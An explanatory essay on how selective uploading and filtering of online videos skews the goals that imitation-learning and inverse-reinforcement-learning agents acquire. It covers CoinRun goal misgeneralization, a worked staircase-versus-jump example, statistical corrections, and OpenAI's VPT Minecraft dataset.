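# Selection bias in online demonstrations and the goals agents learn from them

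## How recorded behaviour becomes an agent's goal, and what goes unrecorded

Many AI agents, meaning programs that choose actions in a game, on a road or on a computer screen, learn partly from demonstrations. A demonstration is a video of someone's actions, with or without the accompanying keypresses or steering commands. Developers like online videos because there are billions of them, and they are cheap and varied. But they are a skewed sample of what people do, because some behaviour is more likely to enter the dataset. Statisticians call this selection bias.

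Driving shows how much posted recordings can differ from ordinary behaviour. American drivers covered about 387,562 miles for every car crash in 2006, according to figures used in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013). At 13,000 miles a year, that is about thirty years of driving. Hardly anyone posts footage of those miles, but a crash caught on a dashboard camera is much more likely to reach the internet. Someone who knew driving only from posted clips would probably overestimate how common crashes are.

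Skewed video can give an agent mistaken beliefs about the road. Whether it can also change what the agent tries to achieve is harder to answer, and depends on how developers turn video into behaviour.

### Three routes from video to behaviour

The simplest way to train an agent on recorded behaviour is behavioural cloning, in which developers train a model to predict what the demonstrator did next from what the demonstrator could see. They look for the policy π (a rule that gives the probability of each action a after an observation o) with the highest total of log π(a | o) over all the recorded moments. That total includes no term for the demonstrator's goal, such as winning a game, reaching a destination or making dinner. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) discusses a further practical obstacle, which is that internet footage shows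 what happened but does not record the actions, such as key presses, that produced it. For games, developers can use an inverse dynamics model, which works out which key the player pressed from the frames before and after. Robots are harder because a human hand and a mechanical gripper do not share a set of possible actions.

Nobody writes a goal into a cloned policy, so it has one only in a behavioural sense. If the policy keeps steering towards the same outcome when the obstacles and starting point change, that outcome is its goal for practical purposes. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, argues that language models can pick up goal-directedness from imitation, because some of the people who wrote their training text were expressing goals. How worrying this is remains in dispute. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter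 (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their conclusion still allows for a much smaller worry, that an agent imitating unrepresentative behaviour will pursue unrepresentative aims.

Other developers learn the goal separately, as a reward, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward that would best explain observed behaviour. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set out the idea in 1998, gives the example of a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is. A popular version of IRL assumes that people choose a course of action τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. One extra unit of reward therefore makes a course of action about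 2.7 times as likely. Under this assumption, IRL can infer the reward of a course of action from how often people choose it.

Inferring rewards from recorded behaviour depends on how often each act appears in the data. If uploads over-represent stunts, the inferred reward for stunts goes up, because the calculation can't distinguish a common act from a commonly posted one. Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt, since several different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Developers can also train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, without inferring people's motives. McCarthy and colleagues describe one variant that rewards a robot for matching a video model's predictions of what comes next. Both approaches make the goal an explicit function, so engineers can at least probe it by comparing its scores for two clips.

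The remaining route uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of possible actions. A planner tries candidate actions in the simulator and picks the one whose predicted result scores best under a separately supplied goal. Skewed footage should then distort the predictions but not the goal. In practice, the model can also influence what the robot tries to do. McCarthy and colleagues note that a model trained to predict internet video also implicitly learns how the people in the videos tend to behave. Some developers use such a model to generate a short video of what the robot should do next, which the robot then carries out. Used this way, the model works as a policy, and the robot picks up the habits of the people filmed.

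### Goal error, belief error and skill gap

Suppose a kitchen robot learns from cooking videos and dinner goes wrong. The robot may have made a goal error, which means it pursued the wrong outcome. For example, it might have spent ten minutes arranging the plates while the food went cold, because people mostly post photogenic dinners. It may instead have made a belief error, which means it wrongly predicted what an action would lead to. It might have left oil on a high flame without predicting a fire, because none of its training videos showed a pan catching fire. Or it may have had a skill gap, which means it was unable to carry out the right action, as when it tries to crack eggs and crushes them.

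Distinguishing these errors matters because they need different fixes. Practice fixes the robot's problem with the eggs, and footage of kitchen fires should fix its problem with the oil. Neither helps with the plates, and more practice would only make the robot better at garnishing. A goal error comes from a misspecified goal, which is an objective that ranks outcomes differently from what people intended. The objective can be explicit, in a reward model, or implicit in a policy that nobody gave an objective.

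A single ruined dinner rarely shows which kind of error a robot made. If the food is cold, the robot may not care about temperature, or it may care but mispredict how fast a sauce cools. Telling the two apart takes an experiment in which the candidate goals require different actions.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment of that kind with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, in this case 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. An algorithm generates the levels, so the agents could not rely on a memorised route.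 The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the agents without further training. The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves, so watching an agent there could not show which goal it had learned. Moving the coin made the two goals distinguishable. The agents had also kept their skill, which rules out a skill gap as the main explanation. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization. Under their formal definition, the agent earns little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a mechanism that optimises nothing. The definition does not specify which reward the agent is pursuing. Heading for a tall, left-facing wall would have fitted the same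 behaviour, and the researchers ran extra tests before settling on "move right".

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor test of whether it has learned to seek the coin, because an agent that simply travels right will often bump into it on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

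A little variety in training greatly changed the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, far more agents went for the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agents could handle coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes, where they had to find a piece of cheese. Those trained with the cheese near one corner kept heading for that corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

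Another Langosco experiment is closer to the problem of selective posting. Agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Keys and chests were present throughout, but their proportions were enough to produce the wrong goal. Selective posting changes proportions far more often than it removes something entirely.

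These agents learned from a correct reward, though, and no one filtered any uploads, so applying the result to demonstrations is an inference. It seems safe to infer that footage in which the coin always lies at the end of the level would leave a cloned policy, or an inferred reward, with the same ambiguity. The remedy is less certain to carry over. In the game, agents that ran past a misplaced coin missed the reward, so a few such levels could teach them a lot, whereas in behavioural cloning an extra 2% of ordinary footage is only 2% of what the model imitates.

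### How ordinary behaviour drops out

The selection function, w, is the probability that a given piece of behaviour ends up in the training data. Many people's decisions affect it, starting with those of the person on camera.

People who know they are being filmed act with an audience in mind. In *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*, Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017) built a dataset from lifestyle vlogs, YouTube videos in which people purport to show their ordinary days under titles such as "Daily Cleaning Routine!". They acknowledge that the routines are somewhat aspirational. Waking at seven to a cup of black coffee may be an ideal, but the way the vlogger pours the coffee is still realistic. The videos therefore preserve the hand movements a robot needs to learn skills, but they are a less reliable guide to people's goals, because vloggers stage the choices that would reveal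 those goals, such as how to spend a morning.

Most behaviour is never filmed. For *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) wanted footage of people doing dull things at home, such as putting groceries in the fridge, and ended up paying people to write short scripts and film themselves acting them out. They hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the pilot, nobody took the job until the pay reached $3 a video, about three times what the researchers estimated it cost to annotate one. Bonuses for recruits and regulars later let them cut the base rate to $1. The resulting dataset, Charades, has 9,848 clips by 267 people. It is also selective, because the workers acted out their idea of a boring day, from prompts whose vocabulary the researchers drew from 549 film scripts.

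Random samples of YouTube suggest that plenty of people upload videos without looking for an audience. Sigurdsson and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they explain the gap by saying that nobody has a reason to upload boring videos because they have no viewers. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew a random sample by guessing video addresses. There are 2^64 possible addresses, and the team needed more than a billion guesses for each of its roughly 10,000 videos, according to *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026). The sample included condo board meetings, homework assignments, family birthdays and classified ads. The median YouTube video has 41 views, and only 4% of videos have more than 10,000.

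The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that video games were the largest topic in a hand-coded subsample, accounting for nearly 30% of the videos. Many of these showed friends playing together with their microphones on. Developers who sample for ordinary play can therefore find plenty of it online. Ordinary housework is harder to find because people upload even obscure videos for a reason, such as marking a birthday or letting absent board members catch up on a meeting, and they seldom have a reason to film themselves opening a refrigerator.

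Writers also leave out ordinary events, and these omissions are easier to count in text. Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often. They suggest that people leave unsaid what the listener already knows and talk about what interests them. The same texts contain plenty of evidence about how people regard murder, so a model trained on the web will not necessarily favour murder over hugging. A clip without commentary may contain much less of that evidence.

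Editing removes more of what people do. Fouhey and colleagues found many vlogs "aggressively trimmed", and had to find the useful moments among monologues and camera pans across well-kept houses. Such cuts tend to remove waiting and second attempts, and people who film lessons have their own reasons to leave out mistakes.

The platform then ranks the videos that are left. According to a figure that Zuckerman and McGrady cite, recommendations drive almost three quarters of YouTube's traffic. In the random sample, sixteen videos account for more than half of all views. A developer who collects videos from well-known channels gets a dataset shaped by this ranking, even though ranking deletes nothing.

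Keyword search introduces a similar bias. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) warn in *TubeStats and TokStats* that it systematically oversamples popular videos, on a site where a video with 150 views is already in the 68th percentile. Search also relies on titles and tags, and few people tag ordinary actions. According to *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (2019), the query "drinking tea" returns mainly unusual videos, such as dogs or birds drinking tea. One image dataset whose makers searched directly for people using microwaves has 22 examples. Fouhey and colleagues found 296 in their vlogs without searching for microwaves, because everyday actions appear in the background of videos about something else. Gordon and Van Durme recommend a similar approach for text, since a sentence like "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, a fact people rarely state.

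The last filter is the laboratory's own. Fouhey and colleagues sent 823 queries to YouTube and got 216,000 candidate videos, of which 23% were relevant. Classifiers and human workers then cut the material to 114,000 short clips of hands touching things. Filtering for hands seems harmless. Laboratories also have a sensible reason to filter for success or high scores, since people in internet videos may act in ways that are sub-optimal or irrelevant to the task, as McCarthy and colleagues point out, and raw video has no labels to separate good from bad. But filtering for success creates survivorship bias, because it leaves cases that ended badly out of the data.

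Fouhey and colleagues measured how some of these gaps affect a trained model. They took a scene classifier trained on 1.8 million tagged photographs and ran it on frames from the vlogs. The right answer was among its top five guesses 85% of the time on its original dataset, but only 43% of the time on the vlogs, where it mistook kitchens for laboratories or ice cream parlours. The tagged photographs showed made beds and clear counters from a flattering distance, and accuracy on the closest views in the vlogs fell to 28.2%. This is solid evidence that selection harms recognition. However, the study didn't train an agent to act, so its finding concerns a model's beliefs and leaves open how selection affects an agent's goals.

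One way to fill the gap is to record people whether or not anything interesting happens. For an early dataset, Activities of Daily Living (2012), twenty volunteers wore cameras at home while they did unscripted chores. This approach avoids uploading, ranking and search. An employer that had staff wear cameras for a whole shift would likewise capture the dull stretches and the fumbles. But recordings made this way cover a narrower range of behaviour. The 2012 dataset runs to about nine hours, and Sigurdsson and colleagues judged that such collections lacked the diversity a model needs to generalise, though they thought crowdsourcing might supply it. Some selection remains, because someone chooses the volunteers and the volunteers know about the camera.

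### Russell's hope

Russell wants machines to learn human values as well as skills from records of human behaviour. He proposes machines whose only purpose is to realise those values. They would start out uncertain about what the values are and learn about them from the choices people make. He thinks this may be workable partly because people have written down and filmed an enormous amount of what they do and how others respond to it. He expects the technology for building models of human values from these records to arrive long before superintelligent AI.

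Russell acknowledges several difficulties. People are irrational and weak-willed, and their powers of calculation are limited; the loser of a chess game, for example, did not lose on purpose. People also differ from one another, and some are evil. These difficulties all concern how well behaviour reflects values. His list omits how well the record reflects behaviour. The plan can work only if the record is a fair sample or the learner knows roughly how the sample is biased.

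Russell has some possible replies. The reactions he mentions in passing could help, since a stunt filmed in front of horrified bystanders includes evidence against the stunt. Online reactions provide less evidence, because 72.6% of videos in the random sample of YouTube had no comments. Posting is also a choice, and a learner that treated it as one could find out what people like to be seen doing, which is useful if it isn't confused with what they want done. Russell also does not want machines to learn only by watching. In his preferred set-up, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person explains and corrects while the robot asks questions, and the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. That protection lasts only as long as the uncertainty does, and a learner that takes uploads for a fair sample of life will grow more confident with every clip, including about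 the things the clips get wrong.

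## A worked example: how selective uploading changes the inferred goal

An invented example shows how uploading alone can change the goal an agent learns. A thousand people play the same level of a game. Near the end they can take a staircase to the exit or try a risky jump straight to it. Of the 900 who take the stairs, 800 finish the level. Of the 100 who jump, 20 land and finish, and 80 fall. Finished stair runs are dull, so players upload 1% of them, and nobody uploads a failed one. Players upload half of the landed jumps, which look impressive, and 10% of the failed jumps, which are funny.

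| What the player did | Runs | Upload rate | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the stairs and finished | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Took the stairs and failed | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Jumped and landed | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Jumped and fell | 80 | 10% | 8 |

Jumps make up 10% of play but 69% of the clips (18 of 26). The clips also make jumps look easier than they are, since 56% of the posted jumps land, compared with 20% of all jumps.

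Suppose a developer trains a behavioural clone on the clips, and the clone is exactly as skilled as the players. It jumps in 69% of its runs and finishes about 41% of all its runs, compared with 82% for the players. An agent that infers a reward from the clips and then maximises it does even worse. Jumping is more common in the clips, so it gets the higher reward, and the agent jumps every time and finishes 20% of its runs.

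The clips exaggerate the odds of landing, but the agents that jump in this example do so because they learned from the clips what to aim for. The mistaken beliefs do no damage by themselves. Suppose the developer uses the clips only to train a world model and supplies the goal of finishing separately. The model predicts success for 56% of jumps and 100% of stair runs. Both figures are too high, but the planner still takes the stairs. Different upload rates could make the beliefs harmful too. If players posted one failed stair run and no failed jumps, the world model would rate the jump as safer.

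### Keeping only the successes

Many developers filter their data for success. Doing that here removes the eight failed jumps and leaves eight stair runs and ten jumps. A clone trained on those clips jumps 56% of the time and finishes 51% of its runs, compared with 41% without filtering, but this is still far below the players' rate.

The same filter works well on a complete record. Only 20 of all 820 successful runs are jumps, so a clone of them would jump 2.4% of the time and finish 87% of its runs. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that in general, if the data include every run, exactly imitating only the successful ones cannot lower the success rate. Russo also shows that the improvement depends on how much the success rate varies between the available actions. In the example, his formula gives a relative improvement of 6.4%, the rise from 82% to 87%.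 When two actions succeed almost equally often, as with slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the filter barely changes the policy.

Developers can also repeat the process by having the improved agent play and training it on its own successes. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this converges to an optimal policy in a broad class of decision problems. In the example, a second round would cut jumps from 2.4% of runs to about 0.6%. But if each round's runs were first filtered the way players choose what to upload, the odds of jumping would rise more than elevenfold each round. The agent would jump in 56% of runs after one round and 93% after two. The proof does not cover this case, because the agent no longer learns from every success.

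### The general result

The calculation does not depend on these particular numbers. In the popular version of IRL, people choose a course of action τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). If people upload τ with probability w(τ), its share of the clips is proportional to the product of the two:

w(τ) × exp(R(τ)) = exp(R(τ) + log w(τ))

The right-hand side has the same form as the original assumption, with R + log w in place of R. A learner that assumes the clips are a fair sample will therefore fit them perfectly and recover R + log w, up to a constant. The constant makes no difference because it adds the same amount to every course of action.

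In the example, the log-odds of jumping (the natural logarithm of the ratio of jumps to stair runs) are log(100/900), or −2.20, among the players and log(18/8), or 0.81, among the clips. Players upload 18% of jumps and 0.89% of stair runs, and the logarithm of the ratio of these rates equals the difference between the two log-odds, 3.01. The learner has added the players' preference for which runs to upload to their preference for which route to take, and the sum favours jumping.

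Economists worked out a version of this result decades ago for surveys that deliberately oversample people who made a rare choice. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, describe it as well known for the multinomial logit, a model of choice that uses the same exponential formula. In that model, ignoring the sampling rates biases only the constants, which represent the fixed appeal of each option. A learner could therefore overrate jumping in general and still learn correctly how much players dislike a longer staircase.

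This result holds only if the upload rate is the same for every jump, and players probably post their longest jumps most. If so, the learner would also conclude that players prefer long jumps. The result also depends on the choice model being a plain logit. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 507,600 travellers choosing between train, car and a proposed high-speed line, using a nested logit, in which some options resemble each other more than the rest. They drew samples in which train passengers were 60% of the travellers instead of 13%. The standard method got most of the parameters significantly wrong, including some that were not constants.

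Selection is harmless when w depends only on the starting situation. Suppose players post more runs from a castle level than from a forest level, regardless of what they did there. Within each level, the upload rate scales the numbers of stair runs and jumps equally, so their proportions stay the same. The learner still learns accurately what people do in each level, but has less evidence about the forest. This assumes that it learns about each situation separately. In neural networks, training on one situation also affects behavior in others, and the agents that hoarded useless keys had learned to do so from a lopsided mix of situations. A dataset with too many castles could have a similar effect.

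### Selecting for luck

A player chooses to jump, but whether the jump lands depends partly on luck. Players are more likely to upload the jumps that land, so the uploaded clips are selected partly for luck, which an agent cannot copy. The problem is likely to be worst for the riskiest behaviour, because rarer successes make more impressive clips.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied agents that learn which actions usually accompany a given result, and then act as if that result were going to happen. Their simplest example has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always earns 1 point. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of these earns 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. If a developer sets 1 point as the target, the agent takes this gamble a third of the time, because a third of the runs that earned exactly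 1 point came from it. The agent therefore averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the gamble's share of those runs stays the same. When the researchers trained such an agent and tried different targets, its best average was −0.02, although it could have earned 1 every time.

They prove that an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a result only if selecting the runs with that result doesn't change the odds of events in the environment. Selecting successful jumps changes those odds greatly, since every jump in the selected data lands.

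Their fix, called ESPER, sorts runs into groups so that a run's group doesn't reveal how chance events turned out. It then labels every run with its group's average result, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. With ESPER, the agent scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 instead of 0.80 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and 0.81 instead of 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. ESPER can undo a filter that a laboratory applied to its own data, because the laboratory still has the unlucky runs. It is much less able to correct the bias if players never posted their unlucky runs. With no failed jumps online, the average success rate for jumping would be 100%, the same as for the posted stair runs.

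### Weighting the clips

A developer who knows the upload rates can undo the skew by counting each clip 1/w times. Each finished stair run counts 100 times, each landed jump twice and each failed jump ten times. The weighted clips represent 800 stair runs and 100 jumps, and 20% of the jumps land, which matches the players' real rate. A clone trained on the weighted clips jumps 11% of the time and finishes 81% of its runs, almost the same as the players.

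The small discrepancy comes from the 100 failed stair runs. None of these were uploaded, so there are no clips to weight. The effect is small here, but if nobody had posted any stair runs, the clips would contain no evidence that the stairs existed. Large weights also make the estimates noisy. Eight clips stand for 800 runs, and by a standard formula the 26 weighted clips provide about as much information as 10 unweighted ones.

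The best-known version of this correction comes from *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977). It needs less information because it weights each choice by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample (documentation for the statistics package choicer, *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*). In the example, a stair clip counts 2.9 times and a jump clip 0.14 times, which brings jumps back to exactly 10%. A game's publisher could probably get the population shares from its server logs, but nobody keeps similar logs of how people load dishwashers. The method also assumes that the clips of each choice are a fair sample of that choice. It counts all jump clips equally, so the landing rate stays at 56%. To correct that too, a developer would need upload rates for each outcome.

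Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, offers a way to correct for selection bias when the selection rates are unknown. He treats the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression, so he estimates that variable and adds it to the regression. He applied the method to women's labour supply, where researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs. The method requires some information about the women without jobs. A video site has no record of the runs that nobody uploaded, so a developer would need another source, such as game logs or a survey of players.

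The weights don't have to be very accurate in this example because the players strongly prefer the stairs. The developer estimates how many times likelier people are to post a clip of a jump than a clip of the stairs. The learner will still infer that players prefer the stairs if this estimate is at least a ninth of the true ratio. There is less room for error when players are more evenly divided.

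### Separating taste from selection

Under the exponential model, a learner can't work out the upload rates from the clips alone, because the distribution of clips depends only on the sum R + log w. The same 26 clips would be just as likely if 69% of players jumped and everyone posted runs at random. Bierlaire and colleagues make the same point about the ordinary logit, where only the sum of an option's appeal and its log sampling rate is identifiable. They could separate the two in their nested model only because they assumed a particular pattern of resemblance between the options. In *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, Qiu, Zheng and Zhang give a statistical test for whether some kind of selection has shaped a set of demonstrations. They mean a person choosing actions to suit a subgoal, though, and detecting that kind of selection would not reveal an upload rate.

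Complete data would remove the bias from selective uploading, but behaviour alone would still not determine the player's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, meaning whatever turns a person's wants into actions. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A player who always takes the stairs might want to take them and be good at getting what they want. They might instead hate the stairs and reliably choose whatever they like least, or want nothing and climb out of habit.

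Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out the last two stories, silly as they may seem, by preferring simpler explanations. The explanation that people would find reasonable, with its detailed mixture of wants and weaknesses, is more complicated than some of the silly ones. It is also about as complicated as one in which the person has the opposite wants and consistently acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone. People do seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

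The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar view through what he calls the easy goal inference problem. A computer with unlimited computing power is given a table of everything a person would do in every possible situation, and has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open. A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He accepts that simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will be enough for designing a city.

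These arguments limit what better sampling can achieve, and they apply to Russell's hope of learning values from the human record even if the record were complete. But they don't rule out correcting for selection bias, because someone with access to the players could measure the upload rate, even though whether a habit is a mistake may depend on assumptions that no measurement can settle.

### How much a wrong assumption costs

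In practice, every learner has a somewhat wrong model of the people it learns from, and the errors matter to the extent that they distort the reward it infers. No published experiment seems to have varied which demonstrations people upload and measured the reward that a learner then recovers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) comes closest. It varied the demonstrations a simulated person could give, while the robot assumed a different set of options. In the paper's everyday example, a shopper picks expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packets will infer a liking for flashy packaging. Missing clips can mislead a learner in the same way if it assumes that people didn't want the options they didn't post.

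Their experiments used small grids containing lava and a goal square. In one, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which ruled out a better route that avoided the lava, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the better route, and it learned a badly wrong reward. In other grids, the researchers drew the sets of options at random. The typical mistake did no harm, because the robot still chose the same behaviour, and some kinds of mistake neither helped nor hurt on average. The worst losses came when the best option was unavailable to the person and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. At the extreme, a robot can take a demonstration as evidence for the opposite of the true reward. Uploading usually removes options without adding any. Mistakes of that kind were milder in their experiments,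 though the lava example is one of them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, which is zero when the two are identical. Their results with simulated biases and real human play in a lunar landing game were consistent with smaller model errors producing smaller reward errors.

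The hopeful result weakens as the divergence between clips and play grows. If players were twice as likely to post a jump as a stair run, the divergence would be about 0.03. At the rates in the example it is about 1.0, more than thirty times as large, and the bound rises in proportion.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure of the distance between two rewards can be small even when the rewards rank every policy in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, they prove that the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee an accurate reward if the observed behaviour changes by even an arbitrarily small amount. This is because people who are nearly indifferent can behave almost identically while having opposite preferences. A population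 that splits 51 to 49 in favour of the stairs behaves almost exactly like one that splits 51 to 49 in favour of jumping, and an error of about 8% in the relative upload rates would be enough to make one look like the other.

Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows that a learner even slightly wrong about what actions lead to can, in the worst case, infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one. The clips could cause this kind of error, because someone who estimated the odds of landing from them would use 56% instead of 20%. Both sets of results can be right, because Skalse and Abate ask what a method can guarantee for every possible reward, whereas Hong and colleagues ask what to expect when behaviour is well-behaved. For clips, a rough correction should be safe where people have strong preferences and unreliable where they are close to indifferent. Mistakes in those close cases usually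 matter less, but they could matter a great deal if people are indifferent between two actions and one of them endangers somebody else.

For a learner, knowing about a demonstrator's bias seems to matter more than having an unbiased demonstrator. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with learners that assumed the standard exponential model. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which sometimes helped. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead. This could beat a wrong assumption, but the approximate planner it required lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They recommend combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases. For uploads,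 that would mean including an estimate, even a crude one, of what people like to post.

### Missing facts and imperfect players

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, May 2026) addresses a related gap in demonstration data, where the records leave out something the person could see. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary IRL might conclude that B is better and that the doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers calculate the smallest adjustment to the reward in each case that would make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. A large adjustment is a sign that something important may be missing. They tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer simulator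 and intensive care records.

Clips leave out facts of this kind too. If a clip doesn't show the life counter, a jump that is sensible for a player with a spare life may look reckless. But the method identifies information missing from the recorded runs, on the assumption that the people in them knew what they were doing. It cannot count the runs that nobody recorded.

Standard methods tend to give a high reward to whatever appears often. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The developer states how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible result, and the method keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of these limits. They prove that this can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators cover enough different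 behaviour.

This approach has an advantage for skewed footage, because a hundred people who behave identically narrow the set of rewards no more than one does. The earlier *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) adds a personal bias for each demonstrator to a shared reward. The log w term has the same form as this bias. But if all uploaders favour jumps to a similar degree, the method has no basis for treating the preference as a bias and can put it in the shared reward instead.

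Kim and colleagues' method avoids that trap only if the developer sets a realistic limit on how far demonstrators can fall short of the best choice, and the clips make this harder. Jumpers finish the level 69 percentage points less often than players who take the stairs, but only 44 points less often in the clips. A developer who set the limit from the clips would rule out the true goal, finishing the level, before the learning began.

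## Minecraft videos: copying play and learning a reward

Minecraft players dig up blocks, build with them and choose their own goals. Some look for diamonds, while others build copies of the Taj Mahal. An agent that learns from their videos needs a source for its own goal, and two projects from 2022 used different ones. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) copied what players did, whatever their goals were. MineDojo, by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, learned a reward from players' spoken commentary.

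Later agents play better than those from either project, but VPT remains useful for studying selection because OpenAI published its search terms and also paid people to play. The paid players provide a comparison group for the online videos.

### How OpenAI chose its videos

For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues searched the web for Minecraft videos using 29 phrases, most of which included the word "survival". In survival mode, players start with nothing and must gather materials, make tools and stay alive. About half of the phrases, such as "minecraft survival for beginners", describe lessons or guides, and about a third describe new worlds or first episodes. They then dropped videos whose titles or descriptions contained certain words, including "timelapse", "multiplayer" and the names of games consoles. This left about 270,000 hours of video.

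Next, the researchers paid five online workers to label 8,800 frames and trained a classifier on the labels. They used it to select about 70,000 hours of "clean" footage, meaning stretches of survival play without a webcam picture, channel logo or subscribe button on the screen.

Some of these choices mainly affect how the footage looks, but others affect what the players are trying to do. The survival filter removes creative mode, where players have unlimited blocks, and with it many people who play to build. The ban on timelapses probably removes more builders, since they often speed up footage of long projects. The ban on multiplayer removes most cooperation and fighting between people. These choices made sense for OpenAI, which wanted footage that resembled its test environment, but they mean that the clone learned from people playing the early part of survival mode, often in videos made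 for beginners.

The researchers also removed idle frames, in which the player presses nothing. People are idle in 35% of frames, but early clones were often idle in 95% or more. Clones trained without the idle frames crafted more items. The arithmetic in the staircase example depends on a clone reproducing the proportions in its data, but the early clones' idleness shows that a real clone can exaggerate a common action even when nobody has selected for it.

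Baker and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model to fill in the missing keypresses. The model infers each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than cloning, where only past frames are available. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play by paid players, and it correctly identified 90.6% of keypresses in paid play left out of its training. They then used it to label the 70,000 hours and trained a clone to predict the labelled actions from past frames.

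### The paid players

OpenAI hired its players on Upwork, a freelancing site, for $20 an hour. It chose the first ten at random from the applicants and did not require experience. At first it told them only to play survival mode "like you normally would". Later it set tasks, such as collecting wood, starting a new world every half hour or building a simple house in ten minutes. These players are a useful comparison because none of them had to decide whether their play was worth uploading. They are not a random sample of Minecraft players, though, and the tasks affected what they did.

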